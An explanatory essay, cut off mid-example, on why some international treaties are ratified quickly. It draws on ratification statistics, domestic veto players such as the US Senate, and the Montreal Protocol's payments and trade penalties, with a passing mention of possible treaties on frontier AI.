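# What drives rapid ratification of international treaties on emerging technology

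## What ratification is and how its speed is measured

A treaty is a written agreement between states. It legally binds only the states that consent to it, and ratification is the formal act by which a state gives that consent. A treaty's reach therefore depends on how many states ratify it, which ones, and how soon. Nearly every state has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, but the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect.

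Scholars and campaigners have proposed several causes of rapid ratification: light obligations, money for states that join, penalties for states that stay out, organised advocacy, domestic groups that stand to gain, and competition to ratify first. Speed matters most when the problem a treaty addresses could change or worsen before the treaty takes effect. In *The Post-Agreement Negotiation Process*, Spector and Korula (1992) worried that environmental damage could become irreversible before governments ratified. Treaties on new technologies, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day), run a similar risk because the technology may change before the rules bind anyone. But "fast" ratification can mean more than one thing, and the figures people usually quote can mislead.

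### From agreed text to binding law

A treaty's first fixed date is its adoption, when negotiators agree on the final text. Adoption does not bind any state. At a conference, negotiators adopt the text by consensus or, unless they have chosen another rule, by a two-thirds vote, according to the United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003).

The text then opens for signature, at a place and for a period that the treaty specifies. This can happen on the day of adoption or months afterwards. Negotiators adopted the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and it opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December.

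A signature usually means that a state supports the text and intends to consider ratifying it, but it does not commit the state to the treaty's obligations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps several nuclear treaties, describes a signature in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* as a sign of willingness to continue the process. A signatory must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. *Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega, 2024) found that, across 51 environmental treaties, the median signature came 35 days after adoption, while the median ratification came after 5.1 years.

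Much of the work in those years is domestic. In most countries the government submits the treaty to the legislature, and it may also have to draft new laws so that it can comply from the first day. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, points out that a signatory has no legal or moral duty to ratify and need not explain a refusal.

A government ratifies a treaty by depositing a formal document, the instrument of ratification, with the treaty's depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the original text and the list of parties. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties. A vote in parliament does not by itself bind the state towards other states, so the date of deposit is used as the date of ratification. Some states deposit an instrument of "acceptance" or "approval" instead, which has the same legal effect. WIPO, the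 UN's intellectual property agency, notes that certain states do so where their constitution does not require the head of state to ratify. A state that never signed can join by "accession", also with the same effect. "Ratification" here covers all of these.

The last step is entry into force, the date on which the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it. Most treaties set a threshold, commonly a number of ratifications, and then a waiting period of between thirty days and twelve months, which gives governments time to pass laws and the depositary time to notify everyone. Some thresholds also depend on which states ratify. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear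 reactors have all ratified it. Drafters write such clauses to bring in necessary states, meaning those without which the treaty cannot achieve its purpose. The United Nations handbook warns that these clauses normally delay entry into force.

### Three measures and some doubtful records

The most common measure of speed is the time from adoption to entry into force. It is easy to look up, and most claims that a treaty set a record rely on it. An alternative is the time a treaty takes to reach a fixed number of parties, such as twenty or sixty, regardless of its own threshold for entry into force. The most demanding measure is the time to near-universal participation, roughly nine in ten states, or about 174 of the UN's 193 members.

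The table lists the main dates. Party totals are approximate because states join and leave, and some totals include organisations such as the European Union.

| Treaty | Adoption | Entry into force | Threshold | Time taken | Parties (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 26 Sep 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 | 3 states | 31 days | 136 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 16 Sep 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 11 parties with two thirds of 1986 consumption | 15 months | 198 |
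| Rights of the Child | 20 Nov 1989 | 2 Sep 1990 | 20 states | 9 months | 196 |
| Rights of Migrant Workers | 18 Dec 1990 | 1 Jul 2003 | 20 states | 12.5 years | 60 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 3 Sep 1992 | 29 Apr 1997 | 65 states | 56 months | 193 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 10 Sep 1996 | Not in force | 44 named states | None | 178 ratifications |
| Landmine treaty | 18 Sep 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 40 states | 17 months | 160 |
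| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 11 Dec 1997 | 16 Feb 2005 | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 CO₂ | 7 years | 192 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 12 Dec 2015 | 4 Nov 2016 | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | 11 months | 195 |
| High seas treaty | 19 Jun 2023 | 17 Jan 2026 | 60 parties | 31 months | Over 60 |

The quickest treaty in the table is the convention on notifying nuclear accidents, which governments wrote in the months after Chernobyl. It took effect 31 days after adoption, based on the dates in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page. The convention required consent from three states and then a thirty-day wait, so the speed shows only that three states consented almost at once. Four decades later it has 136 parties, made up of four international organisations and 132 states, only about two thirds of the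 world's total.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, took 56 months to enter into force, slightly longer than the median of 4.4 years that Mazzega found for environmental treaties, but almost every state has since joined. The Kyoto Protocol took even longer and also ended up with nearly every state as a party. More than nine in ten states have ratified the test-ban treaty, enough to pass the most demanding test of participation, but it has not entered into force because some of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

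The time a treaty takes to enter into force is sometimes a poor measure of how eager states were to join. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect before 1 January 1989 because the negotiators had written that date into the text. States deposited the necessary instruments before then, and the protocol took effect on that date.

Counted from adoption, like the other treaties in the table, the landmine treaty took over 17 months to enter into force. The usual figure of about 15 months counts from its opening for signature in December 1997. Its admirers call it the fastest treaty of its kind to enter into force, but the Convention on the Rights of the Child took less than ten months from adoption. The claim is also wrong if "its kind" means arms control. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water opened for signature on 5 August and took effect on 10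 October, since only its three original parties had to ratify it.

The landmine treaty gathered its ratifications quickly, though not in record time. It needed forty, twice as many as the children's convention, and took effect on the first day of the sixth month after the month in which the fortieth arrived. Since the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, the fortieth ratification must have arrived in September 1998, less than ten months after the treaty opened for signature.

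Treaties can be compared more fairly by measuring how long each took to reach a similar number of parties, leaving out the waiting periods. The Paris Agreement had its 55 parties within ten months of adoption. The high seas treaty, which covers marine life beyond national waters, took 27 months to reach 60, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 50 months to reach 65. *Why Ratify?* (Oberdorster 2008) compared two treaties with the same threshold of twenty ratifications, the children's convention and the convention on migrant workers, which the UN General Assembly adopted about a year later. The children's convention reached the threshold within a year and the migrant workers convention took more than a decade, a gap too large to be explained by differences in their final clauses.

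### The ordinary pace of ratification

Calling a treaty fast implies a comparison with a normal treaty. The *Web Appendix* to a statistical study of 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000 provides the most useful baseline. It gives the hazard of ratification, which is the chance that a state that has not yet ratified a treaty will do so in a given year. This chance is about 1.8 per cent in the year a treaty opens and 2.3 per cent in each of the next two years. It then falls to around 1 per cent a year from the fourth year and to almost nothing after about the fifteenth.

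To see what this implies for 193 states, start with the chance that a state has still not ratified after those three periods, which is 0.982 × 0.977 × 0.977, or about 0.937. So a little over 6 per cent of states have ratified:

193 × (1 − 0.937) ≈ 12 parties

The raw averages in the same appendix are 3 parties after one year, 8 after two, 12 after three, 15 after four and 17 after five. By the end of 2000, the average treaty had 30. Both sets of figures come from the same data, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. The Convention on the Rights of the Child reached twenty parties in under a year, a number the average treaty in this collection had not reached after five.

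If a state's yearly chance of ratifying stayed at 2.3 per cent, it would take about 99 years for nine in ten states to ratify a treaty, and in reality the chance falls as the treaty ages. Reaching that level in five years would require a yearly chance of about 37 per cent, sixteen times the ordinary rate. A slight improvement on the usual process therefore cannot explain the near-universal treaties.

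Counting every country as a possible party to all 255 treaties must pull the average down. The treaties are formally open to every country, but many concern regional matters such as Baltic salmon, desert locusts or the seals of the Wadden Sea, and nobody expects a country like Bolivia to join those. The collection also includes amendments to technical annexes. The effect comes from the counting method, not from reluctance among neighbours to ratify. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of the statistical literature, reports that regional agreements are substantially more likely to attract ratification than global ones.

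Regional treaties probably depress the baseline, perhaps by a good deal. The compilers identified 113 of the 255 treaties as having no obvious regional focus, but they give no separate rate for them. We can calculate an upper limit by assuming that the other 142 treaties were never ratified by anyone. The average for the 113 would then be 255/113 times the overall average, or about 27 parties after three years instead of 12, and 68 by the end of 2000 instead of 30. The true figures for global treaties must be lower, so the average global treaty had at most about a third of the world's states as parties by the end of 2000.

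The baseline is also limited in subject matter, since it covers only treaties that two databases classed as environmental. That category is broad enough to include the Outer Space Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the landmine treaty, but it omits human rights conventions and most trade law.

### What the early studies left out

In 1971, before these large datasets existed, Oscar Schachter and two co-authors examined 81 UN treaties and attributed much of the delay in ratification to governments lacking the staff and money to process treaties and carry them out. Other scholars gave similar explanations for single cases. Japan, for example, took six years to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because the Lockheed bribery scandal had halted parliamentary business.

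Spector and Korula, of the research institute IIASA, found that 33 global environmental treaties took an average of 5.8 years to ratify. Single-issue treaties averaged 4.75 years and those that bundled several issues averaged 7.2. Treaties that restricted industry were among the slowest, which Spector and Korula attributed to domestic business lobbying. They then compared how quickly 30 European countries and the European Community ratified 61 treaties. The average was 4.2 years overall, 3.5 for the Nordic countries, and 2.5 for treaties on the atmosphere, which were the fastest. Ratification tended to come sooner in richer countries and where the public worried about climate change, and later where the public worried about local waste disposal.

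Some of these results rest on limited data. The opinion data covered only 14 countries and the European Community, and the polls dated from 1988–1990, while the treaties went back to 1972, so many governments had ratified long before anyone asked the public the question. The selection of treaties is a bigger weakness. Both samples contained only treaties already in force, and the averages covered only states that had ratified, so stalled treaties were left out instead of being counted as slow. Korula, who describes the European data in more detail, left out the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because it had still not taken effect ten years after its adoption in 1982. The average delay therefore excluded one of the most conspicuous delays of the period.

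The same choice probably explains the study's finding that ratification was speeding up, with the average down to about three years in the 1980s. The treaty list came from a 1991 UN register, so any state that would take ten years to ratify a 1986 treaty had not yet done so and was missing from the average. Recent treaties therefore look fast in such data even if nothing has changed. The *Web Appendix*, with data up to 2000, suggests the opposite trend. Once its model allowed for other influences, the odds of ratification were roughly a quarter lower after the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development.

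Later researchers mostly deal with this through survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live after treatment. It keeps every state in the data from the day a treaty opens, including those that have not ratified, and estimates the chance of ratification year by year. Bellelli and colleagues explain that this method captures both whether a state ratified and how long it took, and can handle ratifications that come after the data end. The change of method may also affect the conclusions. Spector and Korula found no sign that open political systems ratified faster or slower than closed ones, while the later studies in the survey consistently associate democracy with more ratification. Part of that difference may come from geography, since the earlier comparison was confined to Europe, but leaving out the states that never ratified also made such an association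 hard to detect.

Case studies can go wrong in the same way, and no statistical method can correct the error there. Suppose nine out of ten fast treaties had an energetic campaign behind them. If nine out of ten slow treaties did too, campaigning does not separate the fast from the slow, but someone who had read only about the fast ones would not know that. Fast treaties alone can show only that a supposed cause was present. Showing that it made a difference requires studying slow treaties as well, preferably ones that also had the supposed cause.

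Oberdorster studied campaigns for three treaties that took effect quickly and concluded that successful campaigns share three features: a close partnership with an international organisation, a clearly stated norm, and information spread through local networks. These features plausibly help, but her article opens with a slower case, the migrant workers convention. Its campaign had thirteen member organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, and generous funding from the UN and the Mexican government, yet the convention had 37 parties by early 2007, sixteen years after its adoption. Some of the same organisations belonged to the coalition against the use of child soldiers, whose treaty gathered 110 parties in under seven years.

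## What the treaty demands and who must approve it at home

States probably ratify treaties quickly when the treaties place little burden on them. This is the simplest explanation of fast ratification, but it is incomplete because a treaty can be burdensome in different ways. A treaty that obliges a country to close factories is a heavy burden, however loose the wording. A treaty that obliges it to do only what it already does may still contain exact figures, inspections and a court, which leave the government less room to change its mind later. Even a vague and harmless treaty may have to get through a hostile parliament.

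Political scientists call the gap between what a treaty requires of a state and what that state would have done anyway the treaty's "depth". Depth is separate from legal form, which is how precise the obligations are and how far others can monitor and enforce them. Both are separate from the number of veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a state needs before it can ratify. The Kyoto Protocol set precise emission targets and provided for monitoring them, but the targets applied only to industrialised countries. A developing country could therefore ratify a precise, monitored treaty without having to cut its emissions.

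### Shallow treaties and wide membership

States mostly comply with their treaties. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this is largely because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. The same reasoning applies to membership. Each state has a limit to what it will accept, so the least willing states drop out as negotiators raise the requirements. Negotiators who want every state to join must therefore write a treaty that the least willing state can accept.

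Suppose that three countries with equal emissions would accept cuts of at most 5, 20 and 40 per cent. A treaty requiring 5 per cent gets all three and reduces their combined emissions by 5 per cent. A treaty requiring 20 per cent loses the first country but reduces the total by about 13 per cent, so it has fewer members and does more than twice as much. (The gain shrinks if polluting factories move to the country that stayed out.)

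*The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) cites work by Oona Hathaway and others finding that countries were less likely to ratify a human rights treaty if they would have had to change their behaviour, or if the treaty provided for monitoring and enforcement. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, go further, arguing about treaties in general that one nearly every state has joined often just records what its members already had an interest in doing.

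The Montreal Protocol is the obvious counterexample. Nearly every state joined it, although this meant giving up chemicals then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. It also took effect faster than its predecessor, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which contained few substantive obligations but took 42 months to enter into force, against 15 for the protocol. The comparison is imperfect because the convention needed twenty ratifications and the protocol only eleven, and alarm about the ozone layer had grown between the two agreements. Still, the convention's light obligations did not lead governments to ratify it quickly.

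The protocol restricted trade with outsiders and later paid poorer members, so a defender of the simple explanation can fairly say that the net cost of joining was low. But that changes the explanation, because states then joined a demanding treaty that had been made worth their while, not one that negotiators had watered down.

A treaty's depth also varies from one member to another. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its parties to destroy their stockpiles and accept inspections, but most states had no chemical weapons to destroy, so it demanded much less of them than of the United States or Russia. A treaty can therefore have many parties even when the few states that would have to change the most are reluctant, and their participation is often necessary.

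If a treaty requires a government to change nothing, the government has little reason to object to it or to ratify it quickly.

### The effect of precise obligations

Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Legal form is easier to measure because researchers can determine it from the text. Spilker and Koubi did so for 220 environmental treaties open to all countries between 1950 and 2000. They paired each treaty with each of about 160 countries in every year until that country ratified, for a total of about 538,000 observations. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, provisions for monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes.

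One study found that the odds of a given country ratifying in a given year were almost 24 per cent lower for a hard treaty than for a soft one, after controlling for factors such as wealth, democracy and the number of countries that had already joined. The result held whether a treaty needed only one of the three features of a hard treaty to count as hard, or all three.

Softening a hard treaty would help only a little, because ratification is ordinarily so slow. If a state's chance of ratifying the hard version were the usual early 2.3 per cent a year, softening it would raise that chance to about 3 per cent, still far below the 37 per cent a year needed for near-universal participation within five years.

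Spilker and Koubi concede that their measure is crude and captures how precise the rules are, not how much behaviour has to change. For example, they coded the 1946 whaling convention as soft, although its commission later voted to halt commercial whaling, and the convention on desertification as hard. They also coded Kyoto and Montreal as hard, despite their near-universal membership.

The 24 per cent may also partly reflect depth rather than precision, because negotiators presumably write numerical targets more often when a problem is expensive to solve. Spilker and Koubi controlled for whether a treaty dealt with a global problem such as climate change, which should remove some of depth's influence but not all of it. Precision may attract some governments, since a country that intends to keep its promises has reason to prefer a treaty that lets it check whether others are keeping theirs.

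### Parliaments and other veto players

*Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) studies veto players using bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors. These treaties follow a fairly standard format, so differences in how fast they take effect should come mostly from the countries rather than the text. About half were in force within two years of signature, whereas Brazil signed fourteen in the 1990s and ratified none.

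Haftel and Thompson measured the months from signature to entry into force for 2,595 of these treaties, signed by 176 states between 1959 and 2007. They scored each country's ratification procedure as zero if it required no vote in the legislature, one for a simple majority in one house, two for a simple majority in two houses, and three for a supermajority. Since both partners have to ratify, they gave each pair the score of the country with the harder procedure. A score one standard deviation above the average lowered the chance of a waiting treaty taking effect in any given month by more than 25 per cent. The model predicts that almost all treaties will be in force within five years when neither country needs a vote, but only about half when one of them needs a majority in both houses.

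They also tested broader constraints on a government, such as courts, regional authorities and opposition parties. An increase of one standard deviation in these constraints lowered the monthly chance by about 8 per cent. Their graph suggests a larger effect, with about 50 per cent of treaties in force after five years where constraints are low and 25 per cent where they are high. Lowering the monthly chance by 8 per cent twice would reduce the 50 per cent only to about 44 per cent. The model allows some effects to change over time, which may explain the gap, but the direction of this result is more certain than its size.

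Studies of treaties open to all states give less consistent results. Spilker and Koubi found that requiring legislative approval had a significant effect only when approval took a supermajority. The odds of ratification were then about a third lower than in countries where the legislature has no vote. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, tested a general index of political constraints on 52 treaties and found no significant effect.

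Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers measured the obstacles. A general index of political constraints includes bodies that may have no role in approving a particular treaty, and even among investment treaties its effect was much weaker than the formal voting rule's. The zero-to-three scale treats every step as equally important, so it cannot show whether the delay begins with any parliamentary vote or only with the most demanding kind. Spilker and Koubi separated the two, and the evidence is strongest for supermajorities. They report that the United States alone does not account for their result.

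Veto players must also affect treaties that never appear in such data, because governments try not to negotiate or sign treaties they cannot get approved. Haftel and Thompson ran a second model that accounted for which treaties governments signed, and the results were broadly similar. Their interviews with American officials suggest that negotiators consider whether a treaty will be approved but still get surprised. For example, the United States signed an investment treaty with Russia in 1992, and the Senate quickly approved it, but the Russian parliament still had not approved it almost twenty years later.

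This may also help explain why democracies, which tend to have more veto players, do not ratify less. Haftel and Thompson found that treaties took effect about 5 per cent sooner when the countries involved were one standard deviation more democratic. They suggest that open politics makes obstacles easier to see in advance, so governments sign fewer treaties that they would fail to ratify.

### Why signatures come more easily than ratifications

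The people who negotiate a treaty are usually not the people who approve it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, signatures on a UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131 in three months, but ratification was slow in many of the countries that had signed. Elsig and Milewicz use this example to argue that diplomats become attached to treaties they help write. They see their own wording in the text and feel bound to colleagues with whom they have traded concessions, so they press their governments to sign.

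To test this, Elsig and Milewicz examined 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and followed 193 states until the end of 2008. Each additional diplomat in a country's mission to the UN in New York raised its likelihood of signing by between 0.8 and 1.9 per cent, depending on the model, but had no significant effect on ratification. Mission size is a rough measure of participation in a particular negotiation, and it closely tracks a country's overall power. For 13 prominent treaties, however, they could count the delegates each country sent, and delegation size had little to do with national power. Each extra delegate raised the likelihood of signature by 1.5 to 5.3 per cent. Delegation size affected ratification in one model, but the effect disappeared when they added other controls.

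Inviting more states into the negotiations, which diplomats often recommend to build support, seems to produce signatures but not prompt ratification. Established Western democracies dominate the list of most frequent signers, while the new democracies of Eastern Europe lead in ratifying.

Signatures may still help indirectly. David Hugh-Jones, Karolina Milewicz and Hugh Ward argue that early signatures by states with expertise in a subject signal to veto players elsewhere that the treaty is good. This is plausible for technical treaties, which most legislators have neither the time nor the knowledge to judge. But if Elsig and Milewicz are right about why diplomats sign, the signal is noisy, because expert states often write much of the text and may sign partly out of attachment to it.

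### The United States Senate

Many treaties need the United States, whose approval procedure is among the most demanding. After signing, the president decides whether to send the treaty to the Senate. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then decides whether to recommend it to the full chamber, where it needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The president can ratify the treaty only after the Senate approves it. If the treaty also requires a new statute, both houses of Congress must pass it.

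Thimm (2016), in *The United States and Multilateral Treaties*, argues that these institutions explain American reluctance better than the country's power or its belief in an exceptional role. With so many veto players, he writes, the puzzle is how the United States joins any treaties at all. He cites legal scholar Nico Krisch's count of 38 UN treaties that more than half of the world's states had ratified. The United States had ratified 63 per cent of them, compared with an average of 76 per cent for all states and 93 per cent for the G8 group of large economies.

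The UN disability convention, which the US Senate rejected on 4 December 2012, is the clearest case of a treaty failing although it demanded almost nothing. Its drafters had modelled it closely on the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, and as Thimm notes, joining would have required practically no change in US policy. Sixty-one senators voted for it, which would have been enough under a simple-majority rule but was several votes short of the required two thirds. The depth of its demands cannot explain the defeat, and neither can a lack of time, because the Senate did hold the vote.

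The treaty's light demands may even have weakened the case for it. Some legal scholars argue that the United States gains little from human rights treaties because its own law already guarantees those rights. Supporters of a treaty that changes nothing at home have few benefits to point to, while senators who dislike international commitments on principle can still object to being bound.

The Senate often makes treaties shallower by consenting only on condition that the United States may exclude or reinterpret particular obligations. Since it approved the Genocide Convention in 1986, nearly forty years after President Truman signed it, the Senate has also routinely declared that such treaties are not "self-executing", which means that American courts cannot apply them until Congress passes a further law.

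Other treaties stall even when they appear to have enough votes. President Clinton sent the Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994. According to Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, it has had the support of presidents from both parties and more than two thirds of senators, but it has never reached a vote of the full Senate. They explain this by the Senate's limited time for debate, much of which a few determined opponents can use up. A week that a president spends on a treaty could have gone to health care or taxes, which matter more to voters. In 2009 Senator Richard Lugar, then the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that treaties in practice needed near-unanimous support.

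Kelley and Pevehouse tested this on 352 multilateral treaties that the United States signed after 1945 and that were still awaiting a decision at some point after 1967. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and the United States ratified 268. The table gives their main estimates of what lengthened or shortened the wait. "Larger" and "more conservative" mean an increase of one standard deviation.

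| Circumstance | Stage | Estimated effect on the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of Congress from the president's party | President sends treaty | Over 25% longer, about a year |
| Republican instead of Democratic president | President sends treaty | About two years longer |
| More conservative committee chair | Senate consents | Nearly 50% longer, about two and a half years |
| Treaty requires a new statute | Senate consents | About 55% longer, over two years |
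| Last year of a president's first term | Senate consents | About 40% shorter |
| Last year of a president's second term | Senate consents | Over 50% shorter |

Most surprisingly, presidents with many allies in Congress send treaties to the Senate later, which suggests that lack of support is not the only reason treaties stall. These presidents may be using a good year to pass domestic laws. In 2010, when President Obama had majorities in both houses and was pushing through health care reform, the Senate did not approve a single multilateral treaty. However, Kelley and Pevehouse found no reliable effect of this kind once a treaty had reached the Senate.

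The estimate for a president's last year in office deserves less weight because the data contain only three such years. One was 2008, when the Senate approved a burst of treaties. A State Department official told Kelley and Pevehouse that this happened because one committee staffer decided to use a quiet period to clear the backlog. That explanation fits the idea that time is the scarce resource, but it also means that one staffer's decision may account for a good part of the statistical result.

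Kelley and Pevehouse attribute the delay when a treaty needs a new statute to the extra time that Congress has to spend. But a treaty that requires new legislation usually changes something, so the delay could equally reflect resistance to deeper obligations. Their data do not separate these two explanations.

The study establishes fairly well that ordinary opposition still matters a great deal. The ideology of the committee chair has one of the largest effects in the table, and human rights treaties waited over fifteen years longer in the Senate than environmental ones. Scarce time makes that opposition more powerful, because senators who could never assemble the 34 votes needed to block a treaty can still keep it from being brought up by making it take too much time.

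### Executive agreements

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by concluding an executive agreement, which has the same force in international law as a treaty approved by the Senate. Some of these, including most US trade agreements, are "congressional-executive agreements", which Congress authorises or approves through ordinary legislation. This method requires fewer votes in the Senate but also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, so the disability convention might still have failed.

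Many legal scholars want the United States to use congressional-executive agreements more often. Others want the Senate to consent before negotiators settle the final text. Kelley and Pevehouse point out that advance consent would not help with treaties that the Senate considers too unimportant to spend time on.

A president can also make an agreement without a new vote in Congress, which is by far the fastest method. The president must already have the legal authority to carry it out, whether from the Constitution, an existing statute or an earlier treaty. An agreement made on the president's authority alone cannot override a statute or authorize spending that Congress has not approved. This method therefore suits commitments that the United States can meet under its existing laws, which are often shallow. If a treaty required new powers over private companies, for instance, the president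 would normally have to go back to Congress.

The other weakness of executive action is that a later president can undo it. The United States accepted the Paris Agreement by executive action in 2016, and the next president withdrew. Senate approval offers only limited protection against withdrawal. George W. Bush took the United States out of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote, although the Senate had approved the treaty thirty years earlier. A statute that implements a treaty is harder to remove, because a president who leaves the treaty still needs Congress to repeal the law.

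## Payments for joining and penalties for staying out

A government can more easily persuade a hesitant parliament to ratify a treaty if joining brings in money or averts a loss that people at home would notice. Negotiators can write both incentives into the treaty. A side payment is money, technology or other help that a state receives for joining or to cover its costs of complying. An exclusion cost is what a state loses by staying outside, such as trade with the parties or a vote in the treaty's institutions. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade in some chemicals with outsiders, and a treaty on AI might reserve advanced chips or other benefits of AI for its members.

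Payments for joining and penalties for staying out both give countries a reason to join a treaty, but their costs change differently as membership grows. A fund needs more money for every poor country that joins. A trade ban hurts each remaining outsider more as its trading partners join, and it imposes no costs once every country has joined. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals used both, and it is the main evidence that they work.

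### The terms of the Montreal Protocol

The original protocol required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from 1986 levels by 1998. It also required them to freeze their use of three halons, chemicals used mainly for fighting fires.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least 11 parties, accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, had joined. This brought large markets in from the start. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) lists 1986 consumption for nineteen countries and the European Community. The United States and the Community made up about 62 per cent of the listed total, so the protocol could hardly have taken effect without at least one of them. It did take effect without China and India, which together made up about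 4 per cent.

The protocol's trade rules covered products as well as the chemicals themselves. Parties had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons from non-parties in January 1990, a year after the protocol took effect. At first only developing countries had to stop exporting them to non-parties, but from January 1993 the export ban applied to every party. The parties also drew up a list of products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners and aerosols, and agreed to stop importing these from non-parties. Parties that had not objected to the list had a year to comply after it took effect in May 1992. The parties had also promised to study a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which then ranged from electronics to frozen food.

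A state that had not joined could still escape the bans if the parties decided that it was fully complying with the protocol's limits. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when calculating its own consumption, so countries that sold the chemicals had a reason to persuade their customers to join.

South Korea, which joined in 1992, is probably the clearest example of a country that responded to the trade rules. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient, according to the OECD, so a ban on trade in the chemicals alone might not have hurt it for long. Early estimates of the cost of switching to substitutes were also much higher than the aid it could expect. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the trade rules threatened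 its access to the American and European markets.

Electronics firms used CFCs as solvents, which left no detectable trace in the finished goods. In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol accepted expert advice that the costs of banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them would far outweigh the benefits. South Korea joined in 1992, before anyone knew that the parties would drop the threat of such a ban, and seems to have done so partly to avoid a penalty that they never imposed.

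### What China and India asked for

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year had ten extra years to comply, which negotiators expected to reduce the cost of switching. Despite this grace period, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the parties met in London in June 1990.

China and India mattered because their use of CFCs could grow. They had more than a third of the world's people, and economic growth was about to make refrigerators affordable for many of them. In *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Pfluger (2010) reports that by 1989 China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four. If both countries had stayed out and kept building factories, their added CFCs could eventually have outweighed the cuts made by rich countries. Their participation was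 therefore necessary, although the protocol's threshold did not require it.

Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to solve it. China proposed a global fund, financed entirely by industrialised countries, and wanted the more expensive substitutes free of charge. India pressed hardest for technology because it feared having to buy patented chemicals from Western companies, including some that would also be phased out after a few decades. About two thirds of Indian users were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find, let alone regulate.

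The London meeting agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the protocol. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991–1993, with another $80 million, a third of the possible total, to cover China and India if they joined. By comparison, goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion a year in the United States alone. Rich and poor countries each hold seven seats on the fund's executive committee, and any decision put to a vote needs a two-thirds majority in both groups, so recipients can block decisions about how to spend the money.

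China and India got less than they wanted on technology. Developing countries had asked for technology transfers on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but rich countries promised only "fair and most favourable conditions".

China agreed more readily than India. Its refrigerator makers wanted to keep their export markets, its scientists had been urging the government to act, and its environmental agency stood to gain staff and authority by running the projects. India had few such supporters. Its environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, and some Indians saw the aid as a form of foreign control. Pfluger concludes that the payments were the main reason both countries joined, and that the threat of trade sanctions also influenced India.

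The evidence that payments mattered most is weaker than it looks. China and India were bargaining, so they had reason to insist that they would not join without money, whether or not this was true. The timing is also consistent with either payments or trade penalties as the cause. Developing countries began to join in large numbers after the fund was agreed in June 1990, but the ban on imports from non-parties had started only that January, and the ban on products was still to come.

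China and India also did not have to cut their consumption soon after joining. Between 1986 and 1994 China's consumption rose by 95 per cent and India's by 193 per cent, as the grace period allowed. The payments brought in two necessary states years before they had to reduce anything, and this delay probably made joining easier for both governments to accept.

The Montreal Protocol had 163 parties by late 1997. It reached universal ratification in 2009, 22 years after adoption, according to the World Trade Organization's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. Gaining 163 parties in ten years is quick by ordinary standards, but the last few dozen states took longer to join than all the others.

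### The tipping argument

According to the economist Scott Barrett, countries usually struggle to protect something like the ozone layer because each benefits from the others' efforts whether or not it contributes. He argues that the trade ban drew states in by making it more costly to stay outside as membership grew. Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, describes the result as a tipping point that all but forced the remaining countries to join.

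An invented example makes the argument easier to follow. Suppose that complying with a treaty costs a state 6 units and that its own cuts bring it a direct benefit of 1. While it stays outside, it loses 0.1 in trade for every state that has joined. Let *k* be the number of other states already in the treaty. The state compares two results:

- If it joins, it ends up with 1 − 6 = −5.
- If it stays outside, it ends up with −0.1 × *k*.

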